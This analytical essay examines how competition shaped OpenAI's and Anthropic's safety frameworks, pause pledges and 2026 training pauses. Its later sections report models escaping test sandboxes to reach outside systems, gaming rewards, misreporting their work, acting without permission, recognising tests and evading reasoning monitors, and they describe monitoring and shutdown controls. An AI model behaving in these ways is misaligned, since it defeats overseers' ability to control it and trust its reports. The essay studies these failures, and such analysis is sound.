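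The framework wouldn't have stopped the April update. It applies only to harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a risk must be measurable to qualify for regular testing. The new version also removed persuasion, which OpenAI said it would handle through other policies. A safety researcher at another organization called the removal reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). But a risk that is hard to measure can still be serious. OpenAI later included harmful manipulation among the risks it assesses, in a document on complying with new laws in California and the European Union.

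The framework also has a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements for that kind of capability. It must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, and it must then meet these conditions:

- It judges that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
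- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this claim.

The argument for the clause is that one company's caution may achieve little if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. If a rival's model already gives anyone effective help with a cyberattack, OpenAI's safeguards might only send attackers to the rival while still frustrating legitimate security researchers. Setting conditions in advance is also better than quietly lowering a standard under pressure.

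OpenAI isn't alone in reasoning this way. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six developers' frameworks explicitly or implicitly compared risks with those of competitors' models. Williams and colleagues consider the reasoning intuitive but doubt that it works in practice.

The first difficulty is finding out what a rival has done. Labs have trouble measuring even their own models' dangerous abilities, and a rival may keep some of its safeguards secret. A company under pressure to release could easily overestimate how dangerous the rival's model is and underestimate its safeguards.

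Even with perfect information, a second unsafe model can add to the danger. Attackers may not know about the first, may find it harder to use, or may do more damage by combining the two. If each model has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 percent. Williams and colleagues also point out that a chatbot's effects on mental health depend on how many people use it. That is a good argument against judging mental health harms by a rival's conduct, though OpenAI's clause doesn't apply to those harms.

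Small increases can also add up. If six developers each raised the total risk by 3 percent, it would rise by about 19 percent, although each could call its own contribution minor. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of the same gradual rise when developers keep changing the baseline they measure risk against. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the riskiest models already available, which is the only one of the two that shifts when a rival releases a dangerous model.

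*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raised the related worry that each company might act recklessly because it expected its competitors to. OpenAI's wording partly avoids this by requiring confirmation that a rival has acted.

The clause sets a social aspiration for safety, but bases it on the least careful rival instead of the average. Suppose three rivals' safeguards stop 90, 80 and 40 percent of dangerous requests. The average is 70 percent, yet OpenAI could lower its own rate to 41 percent and still be more protective than the third rival. Of the clause's three conditions, only the one about overall risk would prevent this, and it requires the most difficult judgment.

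Another passage of the framework may matter more in everyday decisions. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, decides whether a model's safeguards are enough, it takes into account the risk from other companies' models. That passage doesn't require OpenAI to announce how much the comparison mattered, so a rival's weak safeguards could influence a decision without OpenAI ever formally using the clause.

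The group also only makes recommendations. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, emphasize that the chief executive, or an appointee, can reject its advice or decide without it. The board can reverse the decision. This point about who decides is stronger than their argument that the framework guarantees nothing because it is just a PDF, which is true of any voluntary policy. In December 2025, the chief executive had the authority to relax OpenAI's safeguards in response to a rival and had just declared a code red over one.

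## Anthropic: changes to its pledge to pause

Seven former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. Its first safety framework was stricter about competition than OpenAI's current one. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not justify having one of its own, and it promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, while rapidly catching up with OpenAI, it replaced that promise with a much narrower one that depends partly on what its rivals do.

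### The first Claude and the first policy

Anthropic finished training the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 but didn't release it, saying it wanted to do more safety testing and avoid setting off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Claude didn't reach the public until the following March. If Anthropic's account is right, it put safety first and may have lost many customers to OpenAI as a result. But Anthropic was a small company with few chips, so it may also have had practical reasons not to open a chatbot to millions of people.

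In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs) modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Claude 2, its latest model at the time, was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. ASL-3 required much stronger security and safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply".

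The tests were supposed to give an early warning. Anthropic would repeat them each time a model's effective computing power (a measure that counts better training methods as well as more chips) grew fourfold, and it aimed to set the warning at a sixth of the level at which a model would become dangerous. If danger began at 600 units, the warning would come at 100. A model tested at 99 units would not trigger the warning, but its next test would be due at 396, which would leave time to stop before 600.

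Anthropic also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause". It allowed one exception involving rivals. Anthropic might loosen its rules after consulting governments if, for instance, a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe with AI. Ordinary competition didn't qualify. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, describes the promise to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

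### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before it had established that the model needed them. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models had begun to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk of someone using the models to make a weapon was low. But passing the tests didn't prove that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in.

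The new safeguards included classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Classifiers use computing power and can block legitimate researchers, but Anthropic says the overall burden on the company was reasonable. Anthropic put safety first in this decision but gave up fairly little, since it could still release the model.

Anthropic had also made the standard easier to meet. Eight days before the release, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), few employees could steal a model, and the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting around the safeguards. This argument is reasonable, but one thief could also give a stolen model to many people. In March,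 Anthropic had already dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below.

Anthropic seems to have made some improvements to meet its standard, but also lowered the standard. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic narrowed the standard because it would otherwise have missed it, but a company that sets its own standard can always change it shortly before a launch.

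### The new wording on pausing

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy on February 24, 2026. These are the main differences from the original on pausing:

| Subject | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic promises to pause or delay | Whenever its models outgrow its safeguards | When it has a significant lead, or when all relevant rivals have strong safeguards |
| Rivals' dangerous models | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | Can help justify going ahead |
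| Standard for more dangerous models | Safeguards defined before training | A strong argument that the risk is contained |
| Preparing for a pause | Manage plans and finances to support one | No such promise |

Anthropic's promise to delay when it is in the lead applies only while it keeps that lead. Suppose it is six months ahead and needs eight months to make a model safe. The old policy would require it to wait all eight months, but under the new one it might wait four, decide that its remaining two-month lead was no longer significant, and go ahead with half of the safety work unfinished.

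Anthropic has made no promise to delay if several labs are close in capability and one of them is careless. This may well be the most likely situation, given how often the lead changes and how poor xAI's safety record is.

Both promises to delay apply only to what Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. A model that could help people make biological weapons wouldn't necessarily qualify. Anthropic has since revised the definition twice. In the July version, a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research.

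Anthropic has softened the change a little. In April, it added that it might pause in other situations, and the July version says it would "strongly consider" doing so. This wording allows Anthropic to pause, but nobody could show that it had broken such a promise.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic mainly argues that the public's safety depends on what all developers do. It says that if one company pauses while careless rivals continue, the rivals set the pace of development, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead".

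The company had other reasons too. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, and the American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in regulating AI. Some of the safeguards it had expected to need might also be impossible for one company to provide. The research organization RAND had concluded that security against the most capable governments was "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but this would have defeated their purpose.

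Anthropic deserves some credit for changing the policy openly instead of keeping the words and weakening their meaning. But a promise to pause matters most when a company can't make its next model safe. If the necessary security didn't exist, the 2023 policy clearly required the company to pause until it did.

Anthropic also faced competition before 2026. It had considered its rivals when it wrote the original policy and had decided that their recklessness was no excuse. In the rewrite, it admitted that the situation it feared, in which it would pause while careless rivals moved ahead, had not yet arisen. A board member wrote that the company didn't want to tie itself to the mast, a reference to Odysseus, who had his sailors bind him because he knew he would want to break free and follow the Sirens' song.

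The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes the change as part of a trend in which Anthropic and other developers weaken their commitments as their profit incentives grow. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read an early draft of the revised pledge. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), he thought it showed that Anthropic "believes it needs to shift into triage mode" because methods of measuring and reducing risk weren't keeping up with AI's capabilities. Both explanations could be true, since a company could sincerely believe that pausing alone would be useless and also profit greatly from that belief.

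The rewrite removed an obstacle to future deferrals, but it wasn't itself a deferral, because Anthropic didn't skip or shorten any safety work by publishing it. It also gave advance evidence of what the company's leaders fear. They tie Anthropic's ability to do good to staying near the frontier, so the theory would predict that they will keep building if they are in danger of falling far behind.

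### What Anthropic added

Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish more. It now issues a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it believes the benefits justify the risks. Outside experts must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. If the danger from rivals' models is a major reason for a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders who choose most of the directors, must both approve the report. OpenAI's clause on rivals requires no such approval.

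Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and grades its own progress toward them. It says it needs public goals because this work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". The theory supports that reasoning, and OpenAI's promise of computing power, which had no yearly target, shows how easily managers can put off safety work without such goals.

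The goals on Anthropic's roadmap aren't binding, and the company can change them. They might lead to more safety work without requiring the company to delay a launch until that work is done. Anthropic could meet every goal and still release a model that it would have held back under its 2023 policy.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Within weeks of the rewrite, Anthropic showed that it would still accept losses to keep some of its limits. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, according to Urwin (2026), and the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk, which it had never done to an American company.

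Anthropic had a lot to lose. DW notes that it had been the only AI company cleared for confidential military use. The Pentagon's label also threatened its other business, because the Pentagon wanted all military suppliers to stop contracting with Anthropic. After a judge temporarily blocked the label in March, Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reported that the ruling had eased fears of the company becoming "an industry pariah".

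In August, the same judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to Fortune (2026).

The ruling didn't restore the lost business. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon had finished about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic's technology by June, and that an appeals court declined to suspend separate restrictions while the case over them continues. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that a senior Pentagon official insisted after the August ruling that the label still applied.

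In the same month, Anthropic kept a limit that cost it money and gave up another that could have made it fall behind other labs. Refusing a customer to keep the first is strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders will give up revenue for a stated limit, but weaker evidence that they would pause. Refusing a customer doesn't slow the next model, and it may win over other customers and potential employees. A pause could make Anthropic lose its place at the frontier, which its leaders regard as necessary to its mission.

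### Restricted models and a month-long freeze

Anthropic made several more safety-first decisions after the rewrite. It released Claude Mythos 5, which runs without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks, only to selected partners. On June 9, it released Claude Fable 5, a version that blocks high-risk requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The Next Web reports that Fable 5 came first on all the main benchmarks, briefly putting Anthropic clearly ahead of every other company's public models.

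Anthropic presumably lost sales by keeping Mythos from most customers, although it could sell much of the same capability through Fable. Three days after Fable's release, the White House barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic had to disable both for everyone. The government made that decision, so it isn't much evidence of the company's priorities.

Anthropic had also slowed some of its internal work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes these steps:

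- In February, it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview, an earlier model, after the model began to game its rewards.
- In April, it froze changes for about a month to the tasks it uses in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. It found problems in more than 10 percent of them.
- It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work.
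- After incidents in July, it paused the riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks.

In the July incidents, Claude models gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside tester had left the internet connection open by mistake.

The company admits that by the spring it was creating training tasks faster than it could check them, and that some reviewers had wrongly dismissed warnings. Capability work had gotten ahead of safety work, a smaller-scale version of the problem the original policy was meant to prevent. The freeze was a serious attempt to catch up.

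Some of this work, such as preventing cheating and improving security, also had business value. The lost product features are therefore better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than the three discarded days of training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic had resumed most of the paused work by the time it announced the pause.

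In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler said the changes were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. The 2023 policy was an attempt at predictability. Since Anthropic rewrote it, outsiders have had to rely more on the company's judgment when it makes a decision and its description of that decision afterward.

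### Money and control

Anthropic could more easily afford to slow down in 2026 than in 2023. According to the Longterm Wiki, its annualized revenue was $14 billion in February, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. INDmoney, an investment platform, reports that Anthropic told investors to expect $10.9 billion in revenue and its first operating profit in the second quarter. NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion by late May, more than OpenAI's $852 billion in March.

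Anthropic then sold shares to the public in November and expected to keep about $117 billion from that offering and a private sale, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). But much of this money may not be spare. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to $417 billion in future leases for computing power and infrastructure. The new money would cover a little over a quarter of that. During a pause in training, Anthropic could use some of the chips to serve customers, but it would still have to pay for all of them.

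The October filing for the share sale also set out who controls the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes two special shares that carry no right to profits:

- The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one and uses it to elect a majority of the board. Its four current trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and its powers have no end date.
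- A company owned by the seven founders holds the other, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in that company for 90 days.

Public shareholders therefore can't force Anthropic to hurry. They could still sell their shares, which would hurt employees who own stock and make it harder for the company to raise money. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, but this won't reduce their control. Each had about 240 million shares, so a founder who gave away 80 percent would still own about $4 billion of stock at the November 20 closing price.

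Insulation from investors removes one pressure that can make a company less cautious, but it doesn't reserve any money, chips or time for safety. The founders could use their freedom either to pause for six months or to spend everything on a larger model, and they had already shown they could change the pause policy with the board's approval.

The trust is a more promising safeguard because its members don't run the company. Since April, it has been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers. It can also block a report that relies heavily on rivals' risks. But the February rewrite required the board only to consult the trust, so apart from its say over who sat on the board, the trust may have had little direct power to save the old promise.

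The trust may not be permanent. In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper noting that a supermajority of investors could terminate it. If termination still requires a supermajority of all votes, public shareholders can't end the trust without the founders. That requirement would protect the trust from impatient investors but leave it partly dependent on the people it is supposed to oversee.

### Did leading make Anthropic more careful?

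Some theories predict that a lab that is well ahead will become more cautious, and others predict that it will become more careless. At first sight, Anthropic's record suggests that a lead makes a lab more cautious. It dropped its pledge in February, when it was still worth much less than OpenAI, and made its most costly known safety decisions from April onward, as it moved into the lead.

The growing danger of Anthropic's models could explain this just as well. Anthropic says it began the April security effort partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. A trailing lab with the same model might also have done this. The July incidents can't explain the April freeze, but they probably explain the later pause, which fits the prediction that labs turn their attention to safety after something goes wrong.

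There is less sign of overconfidence, since managers who felt secure would have had little reason to take 150 engineers off products. But Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them just as its revenue was growing fastest, and that success may have been part of the reason.

Anthropic also may never have been far enough ahead to test either prediction. Its clear lead in public models lasted three days before the government's order, and OpenAI and Google have since released strong competitors. A better test would come if a rival overtook Anthropic while Anthropic was preparing a model as dangerous as Mythos. If Anthropic then froze its training tasks for another month, the danger would be the better explanation for its caution. If it kept going, as its new policy would allow, its lead would look more important.

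## OpenAI, August to November 2026: two pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI shortened safety tests to meet launch dates in 2024 and 2025. In the second half of 2026, it paused some training of its newest models twice and scrapped another model weeks before its launch. These are the main events:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI models break into another company's systems during a test |
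| August 7 | OpenAI slows work on Astra, a model that may be dangerously good at cyberattacks |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| Early September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| September 20 | A research model gains limited internet access, and OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| September 28 | OpenAI confirms that it won't release GPT-6.1 Astra |
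| October 1 | The second pause ends |
| November | OpenAI publishes its new risk procedures and releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

### Two warnings in one summer

The July break-in happened during an internal test of how well models could carry out cyberattacks. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI later called the break-in a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated and published their own reports.

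The second warning concerned Astra, which OpenAI said had played no part in the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of the company's safety framework, so it slowed work on the model until the required safeguards were in place.

OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It used the time to strengthen its research systems and monitor more of its models' activity. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it studied smaller ones. Many other Astra workloads had to wait until staff moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work.

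In August 2026, secure computing capacity was scarce, and safety researchers had first priority for it. This is good evidence of a change, because managers had often refused the Superalignment team's requests for chips in 2023 and 2024.

The slowdown delayed Astra only briefly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, concluded that the model had indeed reached the Critical level and would need stronger safeguards. The model was on the market by September 11, at most five weeks after the first warning. OpenAI may have built good safeguards quickly or settled for what it could finish in time.

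### The second pause and the canceled launch

On September 20, a research model found a gap in the new controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that OpenAI stopped the work 2.5 hours later, then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It added two independent barriers to prevent a recurrence.

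The automatic part of the system worked well, but staff seem to have responded slowly. Under the August rules, they were supposed to pause the work if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was a false alarm. Either this alert had a lower priority, or OpenAI missed its deadline by about two hours.

During this pause, OpenAI canceled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI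 Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

The cancellation was a safety-first decision, but OpenAI also had a business reason for it, since customers don't want an agent that misreports its work or does things they didn't ask for. The training pauses are harder to explain by business interest, because they mainly concerned what models might do inside the company and to outsiders.

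OpenAI kept releasing models. It published safety test results for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on October 26, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, that had blocked its work. OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

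OpenAI seems to have canceled a model that was less aligned than its predecessor and released one that was about equally aligned. This is a real standard, but it may not be enough as models become more capable. Suppose two models each ignore their instructions in 1 of 1,000 tasks, but the newer one can do tasks with access to ten times as much money. The newer model's errors can cost far more, even though they are no more frequent.

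The results may also be less reliable than they seem. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that behaves well because it recognizes a test may behave differently in deployment. The new model's low cheating rate in the Gray Swan tests is reassuring but open to the same doubt.

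### What OpenAI changed in its procedures

On November 18, OpenAI set out its new procedures in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it moves from there to the public. Each stage relies on different protections:

- During research, OpenAI assumes that training alone can't yet make a model safe, so it keeps frontier models off the internet during training and monitors everything they do.
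- Once employees use a model for their work, it can reach the internet, company messages and OpenAI's source code. OpenAI therefore tests its alignment first and continues to monitor it closely.
- After a public release, the company also searches for misuse that its automatic filters missed. Outside groups test the most capable models before release.

OpenAI also built a central system, called Control Room, for stopping research work. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that it can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no way to stop. The output also stops if Control Room fails.

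Control Room speeds up a shutdown only once someone has decided to order it. It would have saved nearly all of the 2.5 hours on September 20 if staff had already decided to stop the work and were struggling to shut it down, but very little if they spent most of that time deciding what to do.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the models it watches. This differs from the 20 percent promised to the Superalignment team, which was a share of all the computing power the company had secured. If OpenAI has 100 units and monitors models that use 30 of them, the monitoring takes 6 units, not 20. The extra computing is still sizable and recurs with every run, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company won't pass the cost on to customers.

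Monitoring is ongoing, routine work, unlike a one-time decision to pause. Because OpenAI visibly paused and also put resources into monitoring, its response is stronger evidence of a change in priorities than the pauses alone would be.

Some of the plans remain unfinished. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a company should have to document why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, like those the nuclear and aviation industries use. But OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework for them.

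### The pressure to keep going

OpenAI had strong commercial reasons not to slow down. In *急踩刹车，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Liu (2026) puts OpenAI's second-quarter revenue at $6.7 billion, up 18 percent from the first quarter, and Anthropic's at more than $11.5 billion. OpenAI's operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and some shareholders were disappointed that it wasn't catching up.

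The company's revenue had therefore grown but was well behind its closest rival's. Anthropic also kept releasing models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Both facts should have pushed OpenAI toward deferral. So should its need for money, since it was losing $1.84 for every dollar it took in and needed investors to keep funding it. According to The Next Web, OpenAI was also preparing to go public.

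Computing power was short too. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much capacity. The shortage could discourage heavy monitoring, which uses chips that could serve customers, or encourage a pause in training, which may free some.

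The fall in AI shares came too late to influence the pauses or the canceled launch, since share prices were still near their peak in October. On November 5, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) attributes that fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and possible limits on data centers. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026).

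OpenAI's shares weren't publicly traded, but falling share prices at other companies could still make investors less willing to fund it. Its managers might then rush to show growth. They might also postpone an expensive training run to save money, which outsiders could mistake for caution. OpenAI made its most costly safety decisions while the market was still rising or close to its peak, so those decisions don't show how it would behave when money is hard to raise.

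### Why did OpenAI stop?

The simplest explanation for these decisions is that OpenAI's safety results fell below a standard it already had. Its framework had defined the Critical level in advance, and GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on tests OpenAI had chosen. Each decision followed a particular failure or test result. This fits the theory that managers look for a remedy when they miss a target, and it may explain why earlier safety problems received less attention. The Superalignment team had no yearly target for computing power, and the flattering version of GPT-4o didn't have to pass a sycophancy test.

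But missing a safety target doesn't force a company to stop. OpenAI's testers had only a week for GPT-4o, and the company launched the model even though people involved knew the process had gone badly. In 2026, its leaders also had the authority to reject safety advice. The shortfalls explain why they paid attention to safety, but not why they accepted delays for it.

Fear of lawsuits, lost customers or a government order to stop may explain that better, since a model that breaks into another company's systems can lead to any of these. OpenAI's leaders had seen in June how quickly a government order could take effect, when White House restrictions forced Anthropic to disable its best models. At the time of the August pause, Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening action against AI companies, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms*.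 Siddiqui also mentions resignations and public warnings by former researchers.

Gaba and Greve found that less profitable airlines sold more aircraft after a crash. OpenAI may have been similarly vulnerable, since it was losing far more money than it took in. It called the July break-in a "warning shot" in a report on August 26, before the second pause and the canceled launch, so the phrase meets the requirement that evidence of fear predate the decision it is meant to explain. But it doesn't show whether leaders feared for the company, the public or both.

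Ample money is a weaker explanation. OpenAI's ability to raise huge sums must have made a short pause easier to survive, but it also had plenty of money in 2024, when it was refusing its safety team's requests. By September 2026, chips were also so scarce that it was turning away customers.

OpenAI may also have stopped because other labs and the government were moving in the same direction. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that all the frontier developers had begun to talk about "pacing" their work. At a September staff meeting, Altman discussed coordinating a pause with rivals. One day before the signing of the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, OpenAI confirmed that it was canceling GPT-6.1 Astra. If OpenAI's leaders expected such an agreement, they might have worried less about falling behind rivals.

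This explanation fits September better than August. According to Axios, Anthropic responded to the August announcement by arguing that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary. OpenAI couldn't count on its closest rival to slow down with it. The September pause also began on the day of the incident, so the cause was probably the incident rather than a negotiation.

Liu quotes skeptical online commenters who suspected that the August pause was marketing, or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders couldn't rule out either explanation, but neither fits GPT-6.1 Astra well. The model was reportedly more capable than its predecessors, which doesn't suggest a failed training run, and marketing seems an unlikely motive for announcing that a new product is deceptive.

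The best explanation probably combines the first two. OpenAI had clear safety failures to respond to, and its leaders had new reasons to think ignoring them would endanger the company. The political climate may have helped in September. To separate the two causes, it would help to find a model that failed an internal test when nobody outside OpenAI was worried about AI safety. If OpenAI held that model back, the missed standard would be enough to explain the decision, but if it released the model, the leaders' fear for the company would look more important.

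### How much did the pauses cost?

Two weeks is short compared with the six months OpenAI spent on GPT-4 before releasing it, but it can still matter in a close race. In December 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 only ten days after declaring a code red over Google's progress.

OpenAI wrote in August of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and its November essay *People must remain in control of the future* says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". OpenAI may have overstated these setbacks, because a company that wants credit for caution has reason to exaggerate what it gave up.

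The length of a pause is also a poor measure of how much work it delayed. The August pause covered only some reinforcement learning, and researchers could do other work while they waited. The largest planned run stopped for longer, so it may have been delayed more than the models in the headline. The September pause lasted 11 days but was broader, covering evaluations as well as training. Some of those evaluations were presumably safety tests, so the pause may have delayed safety work too.

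The clearest downside for customers was waiting perhaps a few weeks longer for a better model, since they got GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead of GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI took in about $2.2 billion a month in the second quarter. If a month's delay had cost it 5 percent of that, an invented figure, the loss would have been about $110 million, or less than 1 percent of its operating loss for that quarter.

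This suggests OpenAI could easily bear the immediate loss of sales. The larger risk was that developers and companies would choose a rival's model and not come back. There is no public evidence yet of how many did. The decisions were costly enough to count as safety-first, but they don't show what OpenAI would do if making a model safe took six months.

### What would show attention fading in 2027

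Drug makers became more careful after a serious error, and their caution then declined. If OpenAI follows the same pattern, its attention to safety should have been near its peak in the autumn of 2026. The company would probably keep its written procedures long after it began applying them less strictly.

In August, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as its Sol models. If the overhead of monitoring fell from 20 percent to 10 percent, engineers might have made the software more efficient. It would be a bad sign if they had instead checked fewer runs or raised the capability level at which monitoring begins.

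OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its framework, and the new version could also show a change. If it requires an approved safety case before a training run continues, the people who want to proceed will have to show that doing so is safe. If safety cases are still only an ideal at the end of 2027, and runs continue unless someone objects, the September guidelines will have changed less than they seemed to.

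A drop in reported incidents would be hard to interpret, because it could come from better controls, less searching, or less disclosure. Under OpenAI's current policy, any employee can nominate an incident for publication, and a committee of company leaders settles disagreements. The number of nominations and how many the committee rejects would be more informative than the number of published incidents alone.

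The most informative evidence would come from another model that did slightly worse than its predecessor on honesty. OpenAI canceled the launch of one such model in September 2026, within three months of a serious incident. By late 2027, the people who handled that incident may have moved on, and the company may have public shareholders. If it again cancels a launch while a rival is ahead and money is tight, its caution will have outlasted the incident that caused it. If it releases the model with a promise to fix the problem later, the dates of the tests and the launch should show whether anyone had time to try fixing it first.

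## The race explanation and the 2026 proposals for rules

OpenAI paused twice in 2026 while its closest rival kept releasing models. Economists who study AI as a race would expect such pauses to be rare, because each lab's best move, given what the others are doing, is usually to hurry. A lab that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers, and it is still exposed to whatever its rivals build. This explanation doesn't depend on missed targets or fading attention. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, meaning that everyone would be better off holding back together, but each does better by going ahead.

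If the race explanation is right, clearer safety targets inside a lab would change little, because even a well-run lab would still hurry. Rules that bind every lab at once would matter more.

### Why labs might race toward a loss

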